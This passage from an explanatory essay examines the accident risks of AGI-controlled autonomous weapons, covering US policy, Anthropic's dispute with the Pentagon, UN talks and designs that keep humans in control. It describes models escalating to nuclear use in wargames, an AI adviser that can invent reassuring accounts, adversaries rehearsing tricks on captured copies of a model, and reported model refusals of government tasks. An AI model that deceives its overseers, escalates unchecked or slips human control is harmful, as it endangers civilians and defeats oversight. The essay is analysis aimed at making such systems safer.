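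A trick that fools one drone is more valuable to an enemy when the rest of the fleet runs copies of the same software. An enemy that recovers one intact drone, as Ukrainian specialists did with the Russian V2U, can experiment on it in private until something works, then use the trick against the whole fleet. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes earlier research in which inputs designed to fool one model also fooled others with a similar structure, so a fleet that uses several models might be only partly safe. An enemy can't reset a captured soldier and test him repeatedly, and a trick that works on him may fail on the next soldier.

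Copying also helps the defenders, because an AGI weapon that recognises a trick can warn every other weapon within seconds if its radio works. A warning passed among soldiers spreads more slowly and changes on the way. General intelligence therefore helps most against crude or familiar deceptions, and least against a new one the enemy has rehearsed on the same model.

### Three Mile Island

Some systems fail even when no enemy is deceiving them. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are rare but unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and he called them normal accidents. Complexity means that the parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee, and tight coupling means that a failure in one part spreads to the next before anyone can react.

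His best-known example is the nuclear power plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 a seal leaked, and the moisture got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed and no water got through. A repair tag hid the light that would have shown the valve was closed. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened automatically to let off steam and then stuck open. Its indicator light had failed.

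All this took 13 seconds. The operators faced some 2,000 alarms and could not know which instruments to trust. They found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes, by which time a third of the water around the core had escaped. The core partly melted. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

An AGI in the control room might have shortened those two hours considerably. It could have read all the alarms at once and worked out that a steady loss of water and pressure meant an open valve, whatever the indicator light showed. A faster diagnosis would have given the operators more slack, meaning time and room to recover from a failure.

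Yet the valve that stuck was a safety device. Anything an engineer adds to protect a system can also fail or interact with the rest of it, and an AGI could do so in many more ways than a valve. It might misdiagnose a problem and rearrange the cooling system accordingly. The operators would then have to work out whether the trouble came from the reactor or from the AGI. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), cites aerospace research finding that more autonomous machines can increase the mental work of the people supervising them and leave those people less aware of what is happening.

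The effect of an AGI therefore depends on what its designers connect it to. An AGI that can only diagnose faults and halt an attack gives the system more room to recover from errors, but one that can also redirect other weapons, change their targets and act on their reports links parts that used to be separate.

The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, shows how designers can leave room to catch errors before a weapon fires. Its computer automatically marks no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, and a person must approve every shot. An AGI could take over this final check and would probably be quicker. But if it relied on the same radar data as the rest of the system, a radar fault could defeat both safeguards.

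### Organisations that rarely have accidents

Other researchers are more optimistic than Perrow. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company. They found that some organisations run complex, dangerous systems for years with very few serious accidents. These organisations train constantly and encourage people to report small errors. They also let the person closest to a problem make urgent decisions whatever their rank, so even a junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck can stop a landing.

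UNIDIR sides with Perrow, citing the Chernobyl meltdown, the loss of two space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster as evidence that catastrophes happen despite careful design and training. A list of disasters cannot settle the matter, because it leaves out the organisations that had none. Perrow's claim is also hard to refute, since any accident-free period may have been too short for an accident to occur. An army choosing between two weapons needs to know how often each will fail. Scharre accepts that better engineering and management have made nuclear power and air travel much safer.

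An AGI could fit well into such an organisation. It would have no career to protect, so it could record every small fault, and it could read the reports from every other weapon. But carriers are safe partly because people with different experience watch each other, and copies of one model would overlook the same things. Carrier crews also practise landings every day in conditions close to those of war, but an army cannot practise against a real enemy's machines in peacetime. Careful management would therefore probably prevent more accidents on routine patrols than in the first hours of a war.

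### Machines that react to each other

The day after an American Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Nobody died, and the exchange ended there because both belonged to the same side, whereas an enemy might have fired back.

Autonomous weapons could repeat that exchange many times before a person understood it. If the machines on each side answered every attack ten seconds later with one 1.5 times as large, the tenth answer would come in less than two minutes and be about 58 times the size of the first attack. UNIDIR lists such a "flash war" among the possible causes of failure in autonomous weapons.

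The term comes from the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% in minutes. According to the American regulators' report, an automated program sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell, and the reactions of high-speed trading programs drove prices down further. Some researchers dispute this account. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, and an official said the trader's conduct was significantly responsible for the conditions behind the crash. The crash probably had several causes, as the Three Mile Island accident did.

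The comparison with war has limits. Trading programs react in thousandths of a second, while drones and missiles take time to reach their targets and ammunition eventually runs out, so people may have more time to intervene. Cyber-attacks have no such delay. Losses in war, such as a sunken ship, can also be permanent, whereas prices can recover within the hour. Scharre's main concern is that war has no regulator with the authority to halt a battle. After 2010, market regulators introduced circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when a price falls too fast. These halted trading more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015.

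An AGI might know about the flash crash, recognise that each attack was a response to the last, and hold back. In the example, the fighting grows because each side responds with more than it received. If one side's weapons responded with only 0.6 times as much while the other side continued at 1.5, each pair of responses would reduce the fighting by 10%, so one side's restraint could end the spiral without any agreement. At 0.7, though, the fighting would still grow by 5% with each pair.

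Restraint is dangerous if the attack is a real offensive, and a weapon cannot always determine whether it is. An enemy who knew that the weapons would hold back could also exploit this. Two AGIs could exchange messages instantly, but they would have little reason to believe each other. Scharre notes that in the Petrov case, Soviet leaders could have asked Washington over the hotline whether it had launched missiles, but the Americans would have denied it either way. Turning weapons around in plain view would be more convincing than a message, because it gives up a real advantage.

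Evidence from present-day models doesn't suggest that understanding a spiral is enough to stop it. In Payne's wargames, the models reasoned about their opponents and still used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost every game. The market experiment by Ross and colleagues also suggests that the outcome depends on what the machines believe. Adding more models kept the price closer to its true value when they had accurate information, but made it less accurate when they all read the same false messages. Two AGIs that both believed a false report of an attack might escalate faster than simpler machines that could not read it.

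Armies could build circuit breakers into their weapons, such as a limit on the number of shots fired per hour without a person's approval. Commanders would want to set the limit high, because an enemy might try to use it up with decoys before the real attack. Even so, a limit enforced by separate hardware would work whether or not the AGI had recognised that the fighting was escalating.

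## Whether better weapons lead armies to remove human control

Limiting how many shots a weapon can fire and requiring a person to approve each attack prevent accidents only while the army keeps these safeguards. An army that comes to trust its weapons may drop them. It may also buy more weapons, arm them more heavily and send them further. The army could then make more wrongful attacks overall, even if each weapon were safer than the one it replaced.

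### How safer weapons could do more harm in total

In the earlier invented example, 1,000 narrow weapons made ten isolated errors a day and 1,000 AGI weapons made one. Suppose the army responds to this record by fielding 5,000 AGI weapons and sending each on twice as many missions. Isolated errors would return to ten a day. If the army also loaded each weapon with eight shots instead of four, a fault shared by the whole fleet could cause 40,000 wrongful attacks, up from 4,000.

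The army might still consider this worthwhile, since it could carry out ten times as many missions with the same number of isolated errors. People living under the drones would face as many ordinary accidents as before, and the worst possible disaster would be much worse.

Research on road safety has found a similar effect, in which drivers sometimes, but not always, offset a safety gain by taking more risks. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* that American rules on seat belts and other equipment had saved no lives overall, because better-protected drivers took more risks and killed more pedestrians. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later found that seat-belt laws did reduce deaths, and they saw no clear sign that belted drivers drove more dangerously. But in a 1980s study of Munich taxis, drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively than drivers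 without them and had about as many accidents.

Guided bombs are a closer comparison. In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led forces used more than 200,000 bombs and missiles, about 8% of them guided. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq they used about 29,000, roughly two thirds of them guided. The two wars had different aims, so we can't tell from these figures how much the guided bombs' greater accuracy affected the total, but they are evidence against the idea that a better weapon always leads to more attacks.

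The best example of people removing a human safeguard is Uber's decision to cut the number of people in each of its self-driving test cars from two to one. In March 2018, one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the remaining supervisor had been looking at a phone. This is only one company, and it may have made the cut as much to save money as because it trusted the cars.

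The Pentagon is now tying the size of its drone fleets to how well the drones perform. Owen West and Max Strasiser run Project Agincourt, an effort to speed up the adoption of military robots. In an October 2026 letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". This is a sensible way to buy equipment and should weed out weapons that often fail. It protects much less against a rare fault shared by every copy of a weapon, because the Pentagon could field thousands more copies of a successful weapon before the fault appeared.

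Accidents can also make armies more cautious. After the loss of the Tornado in 2003, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. But if a weapon rarely erred, few accidents would prompt such caution. All this evidence concerns less capable machines, so it shows only that a tendency toward wider use is plausible.

### Supervisors who trust the machine too much

People get worse at catching mistakes as the mistakes become rarer. For *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools among other objects in pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

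If an officer checking a weapon's proposals behaved the same way, over-trust would cancel part of the benefit of a better weapon. If 10% of the proposals were wrong, the officer would miss 16% of the errors, so 1.6% of all proposals would become wrongful attacks. If 1% were wrong, the officer would miss 30% of the errors, and 0.3% of all proposals would become wrongful attacks. A tenfold drop in the weapon's error rate would therefore cut the rate of wrongful attacks only about fivefold.

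In a later experiment by Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff, the extra misses largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their previous answer, apparently because many had come from pressing a key too quickly. If there is time in battle, a few seconds' delay between approval and firing might similarly let operators correct some of their mistakes.

Removing human approval altogether without losing safety requires a much better weapon if the supervising officer catches most mistakes. An officer who catches 80% of mistaken proposals cuts errors to a fifth, so a new weapon acting alone would need a fifth of the old weapon's error rate to be as safe. If the officer catches only 20%, an error rate 20% lower would be enough. An army with inattentive supervisors could therefore correctly conclude that they add little, but it would do better to make them attentive.

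The army's records would seem to support this conclusion. Suppose an officer checks 50 proposals a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. The officer would see a mistake about once every 20 days, and the rest of the log would show only that the officer delayed attacks and agreed with the machine. The army could measure the officer's value by inserting proposals it knows are wrong, as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. This would also make errors easier to notice, because the officer would see them more often.

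Supervisors may also run out of time. If one person watches 20 drones and each picks a target every five minutes, that person has a new target to judge every 15 seconds. Someone who needs 30 seconds to examine a target properly can examine only half of them. Doubling the fleet without adding staff reduces that to a quarter, though the army can still say that someone supervises every weapon.

Removing human control may require little new engineering. Transformer describes the Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine that completes an attack by itself after a person selects the target, and notes that people sometimes remain involved in such weapons only because of a software choice. A commander in a hurry could reverse that choice much faster than testers could check the changed weapon.

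### Pressure to match a faster opponent

Even an army that distrusted its weapons might let them attack without human approval if it expected an enemy to do so first. Suppose two armies would both have fewer accidents if they kept human approval, but if only one dropped it, that army would win more battles. Each has a reason to drop it, whatever the other does. If both do, they have more accidents and neither has an advantage. Transformer compares the wider arms race to this problem, known as the prisoner's dilemma.

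American officials have made adopting AI quickly an explicit goal. In a January 2026 memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Adopting AI quickly is different from making decisions quickly in battle. An army could buy new models quickly and still require a person to approve each strike.

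The dilemma arises only if waiting for human approval makes armies lose battles. The delay often matters little because missiles have to fly, ships have to sail and troops need fuel. The table compares a 30-second check with the time some hypothetical movements would take.

| Movement | Time it takes | A 30-second check as a share of that time |
|---|---|---|
| A missile covers 30 km at 1 km a second | 30 seconds | 100% |
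| A drone covers 20 km at 100 km an hour | 12 minutes | About 4% |
| A ship covers 300 nautical miles at 30 knots | 10 hours | Less than 0.1% |

Defending a ship against the missile leaves no time for human approval, so armed forces already use supervised autonomous weapons for this. An army that dropped approval for the drone would save half a minute out of twelve. Jamming may be a stronger reason to drop it, since a drone that cannot communicate with its operator cannot receive approval.

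The physical argument is weaker for cyber-attacks, which need no flight time. The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, where the pressure to act at machine speed is probably greatest.

AGI could increase the pressure to remove human control even where weapons move slowly, because it would also speed up staff work. If planning a strike takes 24 hours, a lawyer's 30-minute review adds about 2% to the preparation time. If an AGI plans the same strike in ten minutes, the review takes up three quarters of the total and looks like the main obstacle. One of the projects in the January memorandum is meant to develop AI agents for everything from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

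Acting first helps an army only if its decisions are good enough. An army whose fast weapons shoot down its own aircraft loses strength, and an attack on the wrong country's ship could bring a new enemy into the war.

### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's main rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also covers autonomous weapons, so a person need not approve each attack. A commander may exercise judgement earlier, when deciding where to send the weapon and for how long.

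The word "appropriate" is open to interpretation. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it. The flexibility is practical because defending a ship from missiles and hunting people in a city require different amounts of supervision. But it also allows officials who trust an AGI weapon to decide that very little human judgement is appropriate.

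The procedures that accompany the phrase are more demanding. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces use them. They have to check that the weapon can finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it can't. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, its missions or the enemy tactics it is expected to face change substantially. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

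Some weapons don't need this senior review, including supervised ones that defend bases, crewed ships or uncrewed vehicles by attacking objects rather than people. The exemption is reasonable if the supervisor can stop the weapon in time. If the supervisor were overworked or trusted the weapon too much, it would have neither the review nor an effective human check.

#### The January memorandum and Human Rights Watch's reading

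Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed that the January memorandum had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgement. The public text does not support this, since it mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgement. An Associated Press story from June, published by Broadband Breakfast as *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), still described the 2023 directive as current. However, the memorandum has a classified annex, so the public text may not contain everything Hegseth ordered.

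The memorandum could still weaken the directive in practice. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid use of AI, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The directive is department policy, not statute, so the board may be able to waive its reviews, although the memorandum does not address how this power relates to the deputy secretary's existing waiver power. Hegseth also ordered officials to align all existing AI guidance with his instructions.

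Hegseth has also ordered the military to put the latest AI models into use within 30 days of their public release. This may cause little harm in office software. But a weapon that received a new model every few months would need a new senior review each time its algorithms changed substantially, and testers would have to restart their count of clean trials. An army could meet the deadline for weapons only by testing very fast or treating the changes as minor.

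Officials have also been shortening other checks. According to ExecutiveGov, the September memorandum on defences against drones bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and sets a ten-day goal for legal reviews of weapons. Avoiding duplicate reviews need not reduce safety, but "material change" would be hard to define for a model that learns or changes often.

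#### The June order and the new command

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, set a deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 that fell in early September. It requires the update to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. This would rule out a weapon that pursued its own goals, but it would not require a person to approve each attack. A weapon that chose its own targets on a commander's orders would still respect the chain of command.

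Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, describes the order's other demands in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The government wants AI that works beyond expected conditions, follows the commander's intent and can be cut off if it fails. It also wants to stop companies from disabling or materially changing a system in use without its approval. This protects troops from a supplier that withdraws a model mid-battle. However, a company that discovered a shared fault would need the government's approval before correcting it, and the potential damage would grow with every hour of delay.

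The Pentagon does not always follow its own guidance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after it entered use. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of ten authorised posts by February. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten of more than 300 is a small sample. Still, poor monitoring would matter a great deal for a weapon whose rare faults appear only in use.

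Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants the new four-star command meant to use these weapons to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Its mission includes building uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply in large numbers. A single command could improve safety by collecting every accident report in one place, but it might also spread one favoured model, and its flaws, across all the services.

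### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons because it considered present models too unreliable. Amodei, the company's chief executive, accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence.

The Pentagon considers such limits an infringement on the military's authority. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said the department must be able to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026). A serious argument for this position is that voters can remove a government but not the head of a technology company. But "lawful" is a weak test for accidents, because a commander can lawfully use a weapon that later kills the wrong people. The company that trained the weapon's model may know most about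 how it fails.

In March 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to bar military contractors from using the company's products. A California court overturned one designation in August because it found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that the vote was two to one and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October.

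On 18 November, the government urged the full court to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless Anthropic wins, contractors that use its models in government work remain exposed.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court relied partly on Anthropic's ability to influence the model through training and updates, and partly on reports that the model had refused tasks the government requested. Anthropic had later resolved those refusals. Some accidents can be prevented only if the weapon declines a mistaken order, but suppliers who see refusals count against a competitor may train their models not to refuse.

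The refusal has changed the Pentagon's suppliers more than its plans. By September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, Michael told reporters. OpenAI reached its own agreement, which states that nobody will use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. According to Transformer, OpenAI planned to enforce this by keeping its models in data centres rather than on weapons. That prevents a drone without a radio link from running the model. But a model in a data centre could still choose the targets and send them to a small program on the drone, which would only need to recognise them.

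Because Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons is based on reliability, the company could supply a future model for them without changing its position if that model met its standard. Armies might also begin to field such weapons in large numbers at that point, so the danger from shared faults could grow just as the objection ceased to apply.

Supporters of human control would still want someone able to stop the weapon and answer for the attack, however accurate the model became. To justify this on accident risk alone, they would have to show that a person's independent judgement prevents more harm than it causes through delay and error. Many of them also believe that machines should not make decisions to attack at all, a moral claim that accident figures cannot settle.

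### The UN talks

In September 2026, a UN group of governmental experts reached consensus on elements of a possible international instrument on autonomous weapons. The experts did not decide whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

The two-year mandate from the November review conference also asks the group to recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Midway through the conference, 98 states had supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted what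 it called a missed opportunity, Anews reports.

The Red Cross also cited a call by 163 states, in a UN General Assembly committee in October, to negotiate an instrument. That support does not guarantee a treaty, because the convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a binding text. Transformer lists Russia, Israel and the United States among the states that had not backed a binding text by March. The new American command is due to begin work about a year before the experts' mandate ends.

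The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that directly target people. An AGI weapon might escape the first ban if tests eventually convinced governments that they understood it, but the second would apply however well it performed. A ban on targeting people would also remove the need for many of the hardest judgements, such as whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, though an AGI that attacked only vehicles could still mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier.

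### An adviser that argues against the alarm

Armies might use some of AGI's judgement without letting it decide whether to attack. For example, Scharre proposes an AI that argues an alarm is false, but the officer still decides.

An adviser trained to argue one side can usually make a case, so a good argument is weak evidence by itself. Suppose it argues convincingly that the alarm is false in 90% of false alarms and also in 60% of real attacks. An officer who began with even odds and hears a convincing argument should then put the chance of a false alarm at only 60%. An officer who trusts such arguments too much may ignore a real attack, and one who has heard many of them may stop listening and miss an important one.

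The officer should form a view before reading the adviser's case, because the study by Shi and colleagues suggests that people who see a model's answers first may judge worse. In a crisis lasting a few minutes, there may not be time to do both. An enemy who knew about the adviser could also prepare an innocent explanation for a real attack, such as announcing a research launch that morning.

An adviser could also invent a reassuring account as easily as the chatbot in the Chinese ship incident gave an analyst a detailed but mistaken one. The adviser's designers could require it to cite original radar data or messages for every claim. This would make inventions easier to catch but would not reveal what the adviser had left out.

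### An AI that can veto an attack but not start one

In a veto design, a person chooses the target and the AI can only block the strike. This limits the harm an AI with the wrong goals can do, as long as the AI does not also fly the weapon.

The design can fail if people rely on the veto and stop checking. Suppose an officer faces 100 mistaken targets and catches 80, so 20 become wrongful strikes. If a veto blocks three quarters of those 20, only five remain. But if the officer relaxes and catches just 40, the veto leaves 15. If the officer catches fewer than 20, more wrongful strikes get through than before the army installed the veto.

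| Mistaken targets the officer catches, out of 100 | Wrongful strikes without a veto | Wrongful strikes with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 5 |
| 40 | 60 | 15 |
| 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 0 | 100 | 25 |

The veto helps in every row of the table, so the army gains unless the officer's attention falls too far. Testers could measure how far it falls by switching the veto off without warning during exercises.

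An enemy could also provoke vetoes by painting medical symbols on military vehicles or keeping civilians close to them. Troops who lost a battle because of a blocked strike would demand a way to override the AI. If an override took only a single click, using it would soon become a habit. Requiring a second officer and a recorded reason would keep some of the protection. The design suits planned strikes on fixed targets much better than air defence, where a mistaken veto can be deadly.

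### Human–machine teams

In a human–machine team, an AGI could search thousands of images, fly the drone and explain what it had found, while a person judged whether the attack made sense and kept the ability to cancel it. The team could combine the AGI's speed with human knowledge missing from its training. A person is also less likely than another copy of the AGI to share its blind spots.

The evidence that such teams work is mixed. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, mainly in tasks that required a decision. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. As models improve, human involvement could therefore start to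 lower average accuracy, which would give armies a reasonable argument for ending it.

However, average accuracy is an incomplete measure for weapons. A person who makes slightly more isolated errors than an AGI could still be worth keeping if they would notice a fault affecting every copy. In the hypothetical AGI fleet at the break-even point, fleet-wide failures caused about 90% of the harm, so a supervisor who reliably stopped them could make several ordinary mistakes a day and still reduce the total harm. An experiment that scores a few hundred separate decisions would almost never measure this benefit because fleet-wide failures are so rare.

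Teams also need a working radio link and enough people to keep up with the machines. An army whose links fail could limit its drones to targets that a person chose before launch, and let an AI on board cancel the strike. But the drones could not attack targets that appeared during the flight, and the ability to do that is one of the main reasons for wanting an autonomous weapon.
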